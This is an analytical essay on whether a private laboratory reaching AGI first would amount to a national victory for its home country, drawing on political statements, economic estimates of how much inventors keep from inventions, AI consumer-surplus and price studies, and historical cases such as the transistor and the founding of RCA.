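# Whether a private laboratory reaching AGI first amounts to a national victory

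## What it would mean for a nation to win through a private company

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people. The organisations closest to building one are companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. People in the field call them frontier laboratories because they train the most capable AI models. Most are American, and their nearest foreign rivals are Chinese. Politicians often describe the competition as a race that one of the two countries will win. But a company would own the winning system, and the system's value could go to the company, its investors, the cloud partners that supply its computing power, its customers around the world, or its home government, meaning the government of the country where the company has its legal seat and most of its operations.

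President Donald Trump said at a summit in July 2025 that America had started the AI race and that "America is going to win it", according to the White House's *President Trump at AI Summit*. An executive order of the same day, the White House's *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (2025), set the goals of leading at the frontier and having the rest of the world adopt American AI. Company leaders talk the same way. Safra Catz, then chief executive of the software company Oracle, told Trump that the administration's work was "making it possible for America to win", according to the White House's *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025). In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and the heads of rival companies agreed. But Trump answered a day later that "whoever wins AI wins",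 as *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026) reported.

Concluding that America has won because an American company is first requires an argument about who gets what. Trump's July 2025 speech, transcribed in Roll Call's *Donald Trump Delivers an AI Policy Speech and Signs Executive Orders* (2025), gives a good reason to doubt that inference. Trump says that winning will demand "a new spirit of patriotism and national loyalty in Silicon Valley". He then complains that American technology companies built their factories in China, hired workers in India and used Ireland to cut their profits at home. Those companies were already world leaders, yet by Trump's account production, wages and taxable profit had gone abroad.

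### What there is to win

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told a Senate subcommittee in 2023 that AGI would have a cash value of at least $14 quadrillion. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) calculates that this is about 222 times the value of the entire US stock market. Russell's figure is for the technology as a whole, however, and does not show how that value would be divided.

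The strategic value of a first AGI to its holder can be split into profit, use and control. Profit goes to the company and its investors. Cloud partners such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google also take a share, since they rent out the chips and data centres, often own part of the laboratory and resell its models. The home government gets some of the profit as tax. Use is the benefit of working with the system, and it goes to whoever has access, which may include foreign firms and governments. Control is the power to decide who uses the system and for what, and the company has it by default. A government may have the power to block the company from selling or exporting a model without having the power to direct the company to build, hand over or run one for the state's purposes.

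"The nation" is also a wider group than its government. If an American pension fund owns shares in the laboratory, its gains are American gains even if the Treasury never sees them. So are the gains of an American hospital that uses the system well. A national victory would have to pass three tests:

1. The nation, counting its residents and firms as well as its government, holds more of the value than others do.
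2. It holds that value for long enough to matter.
3. Its government can act on it.

Suppose an American laboratory finishes an AGI in January and starts selling access in ninety countries in February, and a Chinese company matches it in August. The American company may profit greatly, but foreign customers will have had the system for all but one month of the seven-month lead. Whether the United States has won anything beyond tax revenue and the gains of its own residents depends on what its government managed to do in that time and whether it could make the company cooperate.

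Officials define winning in different ways. David Sacks, while serving as Trump's AI adviser, said that it would be winning if 80 percent of the world used American technology (quoted in Kahl and Mitre, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*). By that measure, most users would be outside the United States, while America would get the sales revenue and perhaps some leverage as the supplier. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, took a very different view in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), a memo to the president on how to win the AGI competition "as a nation". It recommended "moonshot" programmes modelled on the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. But the US government owned that project and its product, so the comparison assumes a degree of government control that is in doubt when a private company builds AGI.

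### Why "first" may be hard to date

AGI has no agreed test, and the companies pursuing it define it differently. OpenAI's definition, which Leach quotes, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Google's refers to mimicking the cognitive abilities of the human brain. A system could meet one definition and fail the other. The differences between countries may be larger. Several prominent Chinese scientists think that true AGI must have a body and act in the physical world, according to Yi-Ling Liu's Transformer article *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. An American and a Chinese laboratory could therefore each claim to be first and be right by its own definition. OpenAI and Microsoft have used a contractual procedure for declaring AGI, but it binds only those two companies.

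Secrecy adds to the difficulty. Laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell, so outsiders cannot tell from a release when the laboratory reached that capability. OpenAI's Sam Altman told senators in 2023 that the alternative to gradual release was to build a very powerful system in secret and then drop it "on the world all at once". The home government could be among the outsiders. In 2025, Kahl and Mitre complained that US national security agencies did not get early access to the newest models. A lead fails the third test for as long as the government does not know about it.

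For most purposes, the exact date probably matters less than the time between the first system and the next comparable one. That interval is also hard to measure. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* notes that nobody can say with confidence which of two current models is smarter.

### How companies came to speak of a national race

American worry about an AI race with China dates largely from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Companies soon took up the theme. That year, according to Liu, citing earlier reporting in the New Yorker, Altman warned US intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to keep up. One official eventually concluded that the story was "just being used as a sales pitch". In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate about Facebook's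 handling of user data, warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors pull ahead.

Companies selling to the military used the argument about China to ask for bigger budgets. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, which won a $249 million Defense Department deal in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was outspending the United States on AI three to one. In 2024 opponents of AI safety rules used the argument against regulation, much as Zuckerberg had in 2018. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that SB 1047, a California bill requiring safety tests of powerful models, would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its submission to the White House on the 2025 AI plan. It asked for more data centres, more government purchases of AI and looser copyright rules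 on training data in order to beat China. By 2026 a political fund launched by Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had raised over $100 million, partly to oppose policies that might "enable China to gain global AI superiority".

The lobbying looks self-interested mainly because companies with the same national goal favor different policies, each suited to its own business. Anthropic, which trains models, has argued that America stays ahead by keeping advanced chips out of China. Nvidia, which sells the chips, has called export controls "misguided" and said that America wins by sharing its technology with the world. This does not make either company insincere, and Liu allows that some of the people involved are true believers.

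Companies did not invent the idea on their own. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviewed the academic and policy literature and traced the framing largely to state actors and policy commentators, who see AI's military uses as a matter of national security. In 2020 the House Armed Services Committee recommended that the country win "the AI race", according to *Counter-considerations on AI arms races*. Both parties use the language. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) quotes President Biden's farewell address, in which he insisted that America and not China must lead, alongside similar lines from the Republican senator Ted Cruz and the Democrat Maria Cantwell. The slogan's history is a reason to check the claim but does not refute it, because a company can profit from saying something true.

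### The argument over whether the race is real

*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), written by two law professors and published by the legal site Lawfare, is the most thorough recent attack on the idea of an AI race. They argue that a race needs a finish line and that AI has none. The space race more or less ended with the Moon landing, but military AI capabilities can keep accumulating without end, so the only way to win for good would be to conquer the rival or cripple its ability to do AI research. They doubt that anyone who speaks of winning has openly proposed that.

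Their second argument is that AI knowledge leaks. Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI kept quiet about the methods behind o1, its first reasoning model, when it released the model in September 2024. Competitors still learned from the release that the approach worked, and four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek had its own reasoning model. Rivals can also train on a stronger model's outputs, a practice called distillation. Anthropic has reported that three Chinese companies did this with its models, using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges.

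These cases bear on a national victory in different ways. When OpenAI overtook Google, a company lost its lead but the United States kept it. DeepSeek's quick answer to o1 is the kind of leak that counts against a national victory under the second test. Arbel and Tokson also concede that some technologies, such as stealth aircraft and the lithography machines that make advanced chips, have stayed in few hands for decades because they depend on factories and unwritten skills. They would look for a lasting American lead in chips, data centres and electricity. If they are right, much of the advantage a nation can keep lies outside the laboratory that reaches AGI first.

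On the economic side, they see little to keep customers loyal to one model, so a first mover should struggle to hold its market. That would hurt the company's profits more than the nation's use of the technology, since buyers benefit from cheap, interchangeable models. The exception they take most seriously is recursive self-improvement, where an AI system improves its own successors and its advantage compounds. They expect diminishing returns and shortages of hardware and power to limit this advantage, and they expect rivals to enter the same cycle soon after. This is the weakest part of their case because it rests on a forecast about systems better at AI research than the ones they had seen.

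Believers in the race have that exception in mind when they speak of a "decisive strategic advantage", a phrase the philosopher Nick Bostrom used in 2014 for a technological lead large enough for "complete world domination". The writer Dan Wang, quoted at length in the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?*, doubts that an American laboratory would get one, since Chinese laboratories are behind "but not by years" and would probably follow closely unless the advantage were decisive at once. Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the Lowy article, replies that being first has mattered before. The Second World War would have gone differently had Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union built the atomic bomb first. Coming second less clearly mattered as much in the Cold War. How long a lead is "long enough to matter" therefore depends on the kind of rivalry, since a few months could be decisive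 in a war but close to worthless in trade.

Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre do think the competition is real, and they divide it into five races: to innovate, to bring AI into the military and intelligence services, to spread it through the economy, to supply the world's AI infrastructure, and a race to the bottom on safety that both countries should avoid. America's narrow lead is in innovation. China is ahead in factory automation, and Kahl and Mitre warn that the United States could reach the frontier first and still lose the larger contest. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) defends racing on other grounds. It argues that China has a record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding their obligations, so agreed rules on AI would hold back the United States more. This is a reason not to slow down, but it has no bearing on who would own the resulting AI.

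Critics reply that China is not running the race Americans describe. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher quoted in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), concludes that "US-associated actors" built and promoted almost all of the narrative that China is racing to build superintelligence. Ó hÉigeartaigh also co-authored the research behind Liu's article, so the two sources are not independent. Chinese policy documents fit this reading fairly well. The AI+ Initiative, China's main AI plan, does not mention AGI, and the five-year plan of March 2026 mentions only exploring paths towards it. Some Chinese companies say they want AGI, as Chan acknowledged in testimony to Congress in April 2026, but Chinese policymakers care more about other goals, such as efficiency. Published plans are weak evidence of what the Chinese government would do if an American company announced success.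 For the second test, China's abilities matter more than its intentions, because a Chinese laboratory that matched the first AGI would end the American monopoly whatever its government had planned.

In a Hoover Institution (2026) working paper, the historian Niall Ferguson describes two races, one between the superpowers and one among perhaps five companies. Whether OpenAI or Anthropic wins the second race affects which shareholders get rich and which board controls the technology, but both companies are American. A claim of national victory needs evidence about what passes from the winning company to the country.

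Most of that evidence is American because most of the companies are. Economists have measured how much of an invention's value its inventor keeps, but mostly for inventions far narrower than AGI. There are historical cases of private inventions with national stakes, but they arose under governments and markets unlike today's. Ownership records and contracts show who has a claim on the profits, and sales and usage data show who gets the products and how soon rivals catch up. Neither shows who would be in charge in a crisis. That question requires looking at the statutes and at the 2026 confrontations between governments and AI companies, since a legal power may not work when a government tries to use it. Proposals for sharing the profits with the public describe what a government could collect rather than what it collects now. Formal models, such as the one in which RAND researchers weigh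 the benefit of moving first against the risks, can show what a lasting lead would do, but they have to assume how large the benefit is.

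## Economic studies of who keeps the gains from an invention

An invention can be worth a lot to the world but earn little for the company that made it. Economists use the term "appropriability" for the share of an invention's value that the inventor keeps as profit. Most of the rest goes to buyers as consumer surplus, the benefit they get beyond what they pay. If a laboratory kept most of the value of AGI, its owners' nationality would largely decide which country gained, but if buyers kept most of it, their location would matter far more.

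The best-known estimate is from *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), in which the Yale economist William Nordhaus calculated that innovators in American non-farm businesses captured about 2.2 percent of the total value of technological advances between 1948 and 2001. Schumpeterian profits, named after the economist Joseph Schumpeter, are profits above the normal return on investment. A company earns them for as long as rivals cannot match its product.

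### How Nordhaus reached 2.2 percent

Companies do not report their profits from innovation separately, so Nordhaus had to infer them. When a new technology cuts production costs, a firm can lower its prices or keep the saving. If firms keep much of the saving, profit margins should widen noticeably when productivity grows fast. Nordhaus compared margins with productivity growth, both year by year and in ten-year averages, and found that margins widened only slightly. The eight main estimates of first-year appropriability, the share of a new benefit that innovators keep at the start, ranged from 5.9 to 10.4 percent. Nordhaus took 7 percent as the central value.

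That share shrinks as patents expire, rivals copy the product and better products appear. Nordhaus assumed that it shrinks by 20 percent a year, a figure based more on judgment than on measurement. The share and its rate of decline could not both be estimated from the data at once, and an attempt to estimate the rate directly produced impossible negative values. Studies of research spending suggested that an invention's usefulness declines by about 15 percent a year, and Nordhaus reasoned that the inventor's profits decline faster than that.

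Three quantities then determine how large innovators' profits are in the economy as a whole. Call first-year appropriability α, the yearly rate of erosion λ, and the yearly growth in productivity that comes from innovation h. In a steadily growing economy,

innovators' profits as a share of output = αh / (λ − h).

The formula adds up the profits from innovations of every age. An innovation made *s* years ago saves h·e^(hs) relative to today's lower costs, and the inventor still keeps α·e^(−λs) of that saving. If α is 7 percent, λ is 20 percent and productivity growth, h, is about 1.3 percent a year, which is roughly what the estimates imply, profits equal half a percent of output.

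To get from yearly profits to a share of the whole benefit, Nordhaus valued the future at a discount of 10 percent a year (call it r) in an economy growing at 3 percent (g). Ordinary discounting comes close to the published figure. The benefit to society grows with the economy, while the inventor's part also erodes, so

inventor's share of the total = α(r − g) / (r − g + λ).

Innovators would keep 1.8 percent of the total at 7 percent appropriability, and 2.2 percent at 8.3 percent, the average of the eight estimates. Nordhaus also tried erosion rates from 10 to 40 percent a year. The estimated first-year share ranged from under 2 percent to over 20 percent, but faster erosion went with a higher starting share, so the two effects mostly cancelled out. Across all the estimates, innovators kept between 1.3 and 3.3 percent of the total.

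The 2.2 percent figure is an average over very different inventions. *Who Gains from Innovation?* (2004), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, contrasts weather forecasting, where knowledge is public and nobody can charge much for it, with pharmaceuticals, where strong patents let companies keep a large part of the gain. The figure also leaves out the normal return on research spending, which is real income for investors. It is also a poor measure of how gains are divided between countries. Ideas from abroad raise American productivity without raising the profits of American innovators, and the benefit to foreigners from American inventions does not show up in American productivity.

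Nordhaus applied the estimate to the internet boom of the late 1990s. In his example, the "new economy" made up 5 percent of a $10 trillion economy, and its productivity began growing 15 percent a year. If its entrepreneurs kept 90 percent of the benefit, their companies would gain about $5.8 trillion in value, close to what the stock market had added between 1995 and 2000. If they kept 7 percent, the gain would be $410 billion. Nordhaus thought the lower figure far more plausible, since American capitalism "grinds Schumpeterian profits into such a fine powder" that they barely register. Information is also expensive to produce and nearly free to copy, a problem that publishers of printed encyclopedias had already faced.

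The crash of 2000 confirmed this for most internet companies. But a few survivors, such as Amazon, later became some of the most valuable companies in the world, so an average over all firms is a poor guide to how well the winner does.

### What a large company prize would require

If an invention is worth $100 billion to society in its first year and its value grows with the economy, its total value at Nordhaus's growth and discount rates is $100 billion divided by 0.07, or about $1.43 trillion. The table shows how much of that the inventor would keep under different assumptions.

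| First-year share kept | Erosion per year | Inventor's profits, total | Share of total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 20% | $26 billion | 1.8% |
| 7% | 5% | $58 billion | 4.1% |
| 50% | 20% | $185 billion | 13% |
| 50% | 5% | $417 billion | 29% |
| 90% | 5% | $750 billion | 52.5% |

To keep most of an invention's value, a company would need to start with a very high share of the benefit and lose that share very slowly. If it kept half of the first year's benefit, about seven times the historical figure, and rivals caught up at the usual pace, 87 percent of the total would still go to others.

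A small share of the gains can still make a company rich. If the inventor of AGI kept 2.2 percent, Nordhaus's average, of the $14 quadrillion that Stuart Russell estimates AGI would be worth, it would receive about $308 trillion, nearly five times the value of the entire US stock market. Investors could therefore be right to pay huge sums for a laboratory, but the other 98 percent matters more to the country.

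### Dividing the gains between countries

Suppose that home residents own 80 percent of the company and receive 30 percent of the benefit that goes to users. These numbers are illustrative and should be replaced with ownership records and usage data. If the company keeps 1.8 percent of the total value, the home country gets about $31 of every $100, with $1.40 coming through its shares and $29.50 through use. That might be more than any other single country gets, but it is well short of half. The home country's part rises to $45 if the company keeps 29 percent, and to $56 if it keeps 52.5 percent. With these ownership and usage shares, the company has to keep more than 40 percent of the value for its home country to receive more than the rest of the world combined.

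A country can get a large share of the gains from an invention more easily by using it than by owning the company that made it. If the country's residents received 60 percent of the benefit to users, the country would get about $60 of every $100 in total gains, even if the company kept only $1.80.

But the country would get nearly all of that from a foreign company too, as long as the company sold to it promptly and on the same terms. Owning the laboratory adds the $1.40, plus the wages, taxes and normal returns that Nordhaus's figure leaves out. On the historical average, then, having the first company adds little to a country's economic gain. The case for a national victory has to rest on the company keeping far more than inventors usually do, on home users getting earlier or better access, or on control.

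Economists' estimates of profit and consumer surplus do not measure control. A hospital in Brazil benefits equally from an American system whether or not Washington could order the company to cut it off. But if the home government can block sales and foreign users cannot switch to a rival, it can threaten them with the loss of roughly that whole benefit. If they can switch, they would lose only the difference in quality between the two systems.

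Military value, which could be most of what a government gains from a short lead, is missing from the estimates as well.

### What AI users gain now

Early measurements of AI seem to fit the historical pattern. Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, asked American adults who use AI tools whether they would give up all of them for a month in return for one sum, drawn at random for each person from seven amounts between $1 and $500. The researchers fitted a demand curve to the answers and took the area under it as the average value of access. That average was $124.50 a month in March 2026, or $172 billion a year for 115 million users, up from $116 billion a year in July 2025. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, put the total at $183 billion for July 2026. The increase since March came from new users, because the value per user fell slightly.

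Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes the team's estimate of $97 billion in consumer surplus for 2024, compared with roughly $7 billion in US revenue for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google. Collis concluded that about 93 percent of the gains went to consumers. That split is much closer to what Nordhaus found than to a winner-takes-all outcome.

The comparison is rough. Revenue is not profit, so the companies kept less than the 7 percent. But the later study compares the surplus only with consumer revenue, about $14.2 billion worldwide in 2025, and leaves out both sales to businesses and the surplus from business use. Business sales matter a great deal to a laboratory like Anthropic, which spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

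The average also depends on a minority of users who value AI highly. The median user would have given up AI for about $11 a month, while 12 percent refused even $500. Because the researchers counted no value above $500, they may have underestimated the total.

The wording of the survey question matters most for judging a national victory, because respondents had to imagine losing every AI tool, whichever company made it. Their answers measure the value of having AI at all, which is much larger than the value of having the leader's AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in how much users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude valued access, and suggest the tools may be close substitutes for the average user. Americans who lost the best model but kept the second best would probably lose only a small part of the $183 billion.

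Some of the surplus may also be temporary. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, suspect that AI companies are charging low prices for now to grow quickly. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy*, notes that the frontier laboratories run at a loss and do not expect steady profits until about 2029 or 2030. Investors are thus subsidizing part of what users gain today, betting that they can raise margins later.

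### Whether falling prices will keep profits low

The price of a given level of AI performance is falling very fast. In *The plunging price of thought*, a report from the research group Epoch AI, Emberson and Roodman (2026) tracked the lowest cost of reaching fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by about 47 percent a quarter, or 13-fold a year.

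In one example from *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science, at an average cost of 30 cents a question in January 2025. Less than eighteen months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. By Roodman and Bye's comparison, the price of AI has fallen four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing and 18 times as fast as that of lithium batteries. Other methods give slower declines. *The Price of Progress* (2025), for instance, estimates that the price falls by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and attributes this to economic forces, better hardware and better algorithms.

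If profits from a given capability fell as fast as its price, even a monopolist's head start would be worth little. A laboratory that kept half of the first-year benefit, and whose profit then shrank 13-fold a year, would keep about 1.3 percent of the total benefit, less than the average share Nordhaus estimated.

A laboratory's profit does not have to fall when its price does. If its price drops from 30 cents to 3 cents while its cost drops from 20 cents to 2 cents, it keeps the same percentage margin and may sell far more. *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* (Tabarrok, 2026) argues from Epoch AI's figures that leading models are themselves getting cheaper to run at any given level of performance. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are therefore less of a threat to the leaders than they look.

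The time rivals take to catch up is better evidence of how fast profits erode than price is. In 2025 the best open models that could run on a single consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less, according to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*. This lag suggests that profits from any fixed capability erode much faster than 20 percent a year, and that a company has to keep producing better models to hold its margin.

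### Why AGI could be an exception

The historical average might not hold for AGI if one company no longer faced close competition. Training a leading model is very expensive, while copying software onto more machines is quick and cheap. Growiec and colleagues think this combination favors natural monopolies, in which a single supplier can serve the market more cheaply than several can. A monopolist could both raise appropriability and slow erosion, as the larger prizes in the table require. So far, though, several companies have paid to enter the market.

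Scarce compute could also keep prices up. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, so a laboratory with a better model might not be able to serve everyone and could sell to the highest bidders. It would have to share the gain with whoever owns the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Scarcity therefore makes large gains for the AI industry more likely, but it helps the first laboratory less. It may still help the laboratory's home country if the chip designers and data-centre owners are based there, though official statistics can understate that gain. Epoch AI estimates that they miss most of the income Nvidia generates in the United States, and so understate American GDP growth by about 0.3 percentage points.

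The most serious exception is recursive self-improvement, because the laboratory could improve on each capability before rivals had matched it, and its profits would hardly erode. But Epoch AI's Phil Trammell argues that millions of automated researchers would still have to divide their work, coordinate and combine the results, which could slow progress even after AI had taken over research.

Nordhaus's formula is also unreliable for an economy that grows that fast. As h approaches λ, the formula gives ever larger profits. With 7 percent appropriability and 20 percent erosion, innovators' profits are half a percent of output when productivity grows 1.3 percent a year, 7 percent when it grows 10 percent, and 21 percent when it grows 15 percent. At 20 percent growth the formula has no finite answer, because past savings grow as fast as the innovators' claims on them fade. The American record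 from 1948 to 2001 includes no growth this fast, so it is decent evidence about an AGI that spreads like earlier technologies but poor evidence about one that sets off explosive growth.

### Two models of AI owned abroad

Leonard Wossnig's simulation assumes the opposite of what Nordhaus found. A foreign company owns the AI and earns a lasting rent (profit above the normal return) from every country that uses it. The simulated economy has a routine sector, where people work with robots, and a cognitive sector, where they work with AI. The AI's owner charges a licence fee equal to 25 percent of the value that the cognitive sector adds. In the mature economy, this rent is about 13 percent of national output each year, roughly 25 times the share that Nordhaus's estimates imply for all innovators combined.

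Wossnig then tested which taxes could recover some of the money and whether they would stop the foreign owner from using its profits to buy up the country's capital.

| Policy in the importing country | Revenue (% of output) | Foreign-owned share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| No special tax | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on robot income | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees sent abroad, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
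| Robot tax, AI levy and data centres at home | 5.2 | 48% |

Corporate tax collects almost nothing, because the local business deducts the licence fee as a cost. The robot tax works but does not capture the AI rent. Moving the data centres into the country makes no lasting difference on its own. The ranking of the taxes stayed the same when Wossnig varied the owner's share from 10 to 40 percent. But an owner that shifts its profits on paper to a low-tax country can avoid part of the levy.

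When Wossnig assumed a domestic owner, as in the American case, the rent stayed in the country but went mostly to people who already owned capital. The Gini coefficient for wealth, which runs from 0 (perfect equality) to 1 (one person owns everything), was about 0.60 with a domestic owner and 0.54 with a foreign one. The United States would gain as a country in this scenario, but many Americans might receive little of that gain without taxes on wealth or capital.

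Wossnig warns that the rent is an assumption and its size illustrative, so the simulation is not evidence that a large rent is likely. If the owner's pricing power grows and AI takes over more of production, the rent could approach half of output. If competitors catch up, it could disappear, leaving the importing country with cheaper AI and no rent to tax. The 69 percent figure depends on the owner reinvesting all its profits locally. If the owner spent them all on the country's goods instead, foreign ownership would fall to zero, but the economy would be about a quarter to a third smaller. Wossnig also acknowledges largely ignoring consumer surplus, which Nordhaus found to be by far the largest part of the gain.

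Growiec and colleagues model an economy in which production needs both thinking, by people or AI, and physical equipment, including computers and robots. Once AI can do all the thinking, the supply of people no longer limits production. Software can be copied onto whatever hardware exists, so hardware becomes the scarce input. Its share of income tends towards 100 percent, while the shares of human work and AI software tend to zero. Wossnig instead expects competition to reduce the return on hardware while AI models keep earning rents.

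Neither result comes from data. Growiec and colleagues leave monopoly power out of their framework and assume that each input earns roughly what it contributes, so they have not shown that a dominant laboratory would lose its monopoly profits. They also allow that the AI share could rise sharply before hardware becomes the limit. A laboratory might then earn a great deal in the first years before the gains move to whoever owns the hardware.

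In that case the first laboratory's home country would have to use the early years to build data centres, robots and power plants, or to buy them abroad. Ownership would matter more than location because, in the model, a country loses the income from any hardware that foreigners own. A data centre in Texas that belonged to a foreign fund would add much less to American income than one that belonged to Americans.

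## Historical cases of private inventions with national stakes

On average, inventors have kept about 2 percent of the value of their inventions, but this average is a poor guide to inventions that governments see as a source of national power. Governments have handled those in very different ways. American antitrust officials pushed the telephone company AT&T to share the transistor. The US Navy helped move a British-owned radio business into American hands. The British government let Google buy DeepMind, a London AI laboratory.

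| Invention | Profit | Use | Control | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistor (1947) | Mostly firms other than AT&T, in America and Japan | US military early, then worldwide | AT&T, until it licensed the patents and then lost the right to charge for them | Sony had a licence within about 6 years |
| Radio (1890s) | British investors, then American ones | Shipping, navies and telegraph customers in many countries | Marconi's companies, then the managers of RCA | American ownership after about 22 years |
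| DeepMind (2010) | Google's shareholders | Worldwide | The founders in part, then Google | Sold after 4 years, run from California after 12 more |

### The transistor

Three physicists at Bell Laboratories, AT&T's research arm, built the first transistor in 1947. Transistors switch or amplify electric current, which had required bulky, fragile vacuum tubes. In January 1949, the US government sued to separate AT&T from its manufacturing subsidiary, Western Electric. While the case was pending, AT&T's managers were reluctant to draw attention to the company's market power by charging high prices for transistor licenses, according to *Fostering the Diffusion of General Purpose Technologies* (Nagler, Schnitzer and Watzinger, 2021). Some Bell engineers also favored licensing because they expected to learn from other companies' improvements.

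Bell briefed military users on the transistor first, in September 1951. Computer History Museum's *1952* describes nine days of teaching and a factory visit in April 1952 for more than 100 people from about 40 companies. A licence required a $25,000 advance against royalties of 5 percent of the transistor's selling price, a rate Bell cut to 2 percent in 1953. Forty such advances total $1 million, a trivial sum for a company with billions in yearly revenue.

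To measure the effect, Nagler and colleagues compared how often later patents cited Bell's transistor patents with how often they cited similar patents from other companies. Citations of the Bell patents jumped after 1952, especially in other fields of technology, and young and small companies accounted for a disproportionate share of the increase. The later cut in royalties made no visible difference, so access and teaching seem to have mattered more than the price.

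The antitrust case ended in 1956 with a consent decree, a court-enforced settlement. AT&T had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents free of charge and stay out of every business except telecommunications. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) estimates that other companies' citations of those patents rose 17 percent in the first five years. Citations rose 32 percent among start-ups and individual inventors, but only 6 percent among large, old companies. They did not increase in telephone equipment, where AT&T's operating companies kept buying from Western Electric.

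The Defense Department protected AT&T while the Justice Department was trying to break it up. In 1952 it helped AT&T get the lawsuit frozen because of the Korean War. Defense Secretary Charles Wilson later wrote that splitting off Western Electric would be "contrary to the vital interests of our nation". The Pentagon wanted Bell's research and got it without owning the company or keeping the transistor from others. By 1962 almost all new American airborne navigation, bombing and fire-control systems used transistors, according to the economist Richard Nelson, whom Nagler and colleagues quote.

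Japanese firms took full advantage of the consumer market. Masaru Ibuka, a founder of the company that became Sony, took a licence in 1953, although the Computer History Museum places Sony at the 1952 symposium. Sony sold its first transistor radio in 1955. Other Japanese companies followed, and Japan became the world's largest maker of transistors, according to the Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Japan Semiconductor Innovation 50*. Time's *Giant of the Midgets* reported that many American firms were concentrating on industrial and military customers at the time.

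Japanese imports reportedly rose from 2 percent of the American radio market in 1955 to 93 percent in 1973. Moteff (1996), in *The Role of DoD's Investment in Electronics*, repeated these figures from Sobel's *RCA* (1986) but warned that Sobel gave no source for them. Moteff also asked whether military contracts had deprived American consumer electronics of money and engineers. Military spending did not appear to have drawn capital away directly, and there was too little data to tell whether it had drawn away engineers.

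America lost the radio business but built a much larger one in chips and computers. Gordon Teal left Bell Labs for Texas Instruments, and William Shockley, one of the transistor's inventors, left to start a semiconductor company in Palo Alto. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, said the antitrust suit against AT&T had allowed the independent chip industry "to really get started". If Moore was right, the United States gained a great deal because AT&T lost its exclusive hold on the transistor.

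### Radio and the creation of RCA

Guglielmo Marconi founded his wireless company in England in 1897, and its American subsidiary became the main commercial radio operator in the United States. In 1919 the British company offered General Electric about $3 million for 24 Alexanderson alternators, the best long-distance transmitters of the time, and wanted exclusive use of the design. Britain already dominated undersea telegraph cables, and American naval officers feared that it would dominate radio too.

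*History of Communications-Electronics in the United States Navy* (Howeth, 1963) recounts how the Navy persuaded General Electric not to sell its alternator to Marconi. Franklin Roosevelt, then acting secretary of the Navy, asked the company to confer with the department before signing anything. Two officers, William Bullard and Stanford Hooper, met the company's directors in New York in April, appealed to their patriotism and mentioned President Wilson's interest. The directors replied that they owed their shareholders a return on the alternator and that no American company could buy it, but they broke off the talks with Marconi anyway. What Wilson had told Bullard is uncertain, because nobody looked into the president's role until 1929, when both Wilson and Bullard were dead.

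The officers then helped General Electric plan an American operating company and promised to seek a monopoly charter for it. But Navy Secretary Josephus Daniels, who wanted the government itself to own radio, put off signing the agreement. General Electric went ahead without him and bought the British-held shares of American Marconi from owners who feared that Congress might ban foreign control of radio stations. In October 1919, less than seven months after telling the Navy about the planned sale, General Electric formed the Radio Corporation of America (RCA). For the staff, the only change was "a different company name on the pay check". RCA's charter required American directors and capped foreigners' voting stock at 20 percent, and Bullard sat in on board meetings.

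American ownership did not make RCA obey the Navy. RCA refused to sell vacuum tubes to rival radio operators, or to shipowners who did not also take its equipment or maintenance service. In December 1920 Hooper complained that a few people at RCA were obstructing efforts to serve the government and the public. A month later he warned that the Navy might withdraw from its agreements, but RCA did not relax its sales policy until 1922, and then only with restrictions. It also refused to share its patents in exchange for a licence to use the government's patents. Howeth was a Navy captain and sides with the Navy in these disputes, but his account is still evidence that the Navy had little control over RCA.

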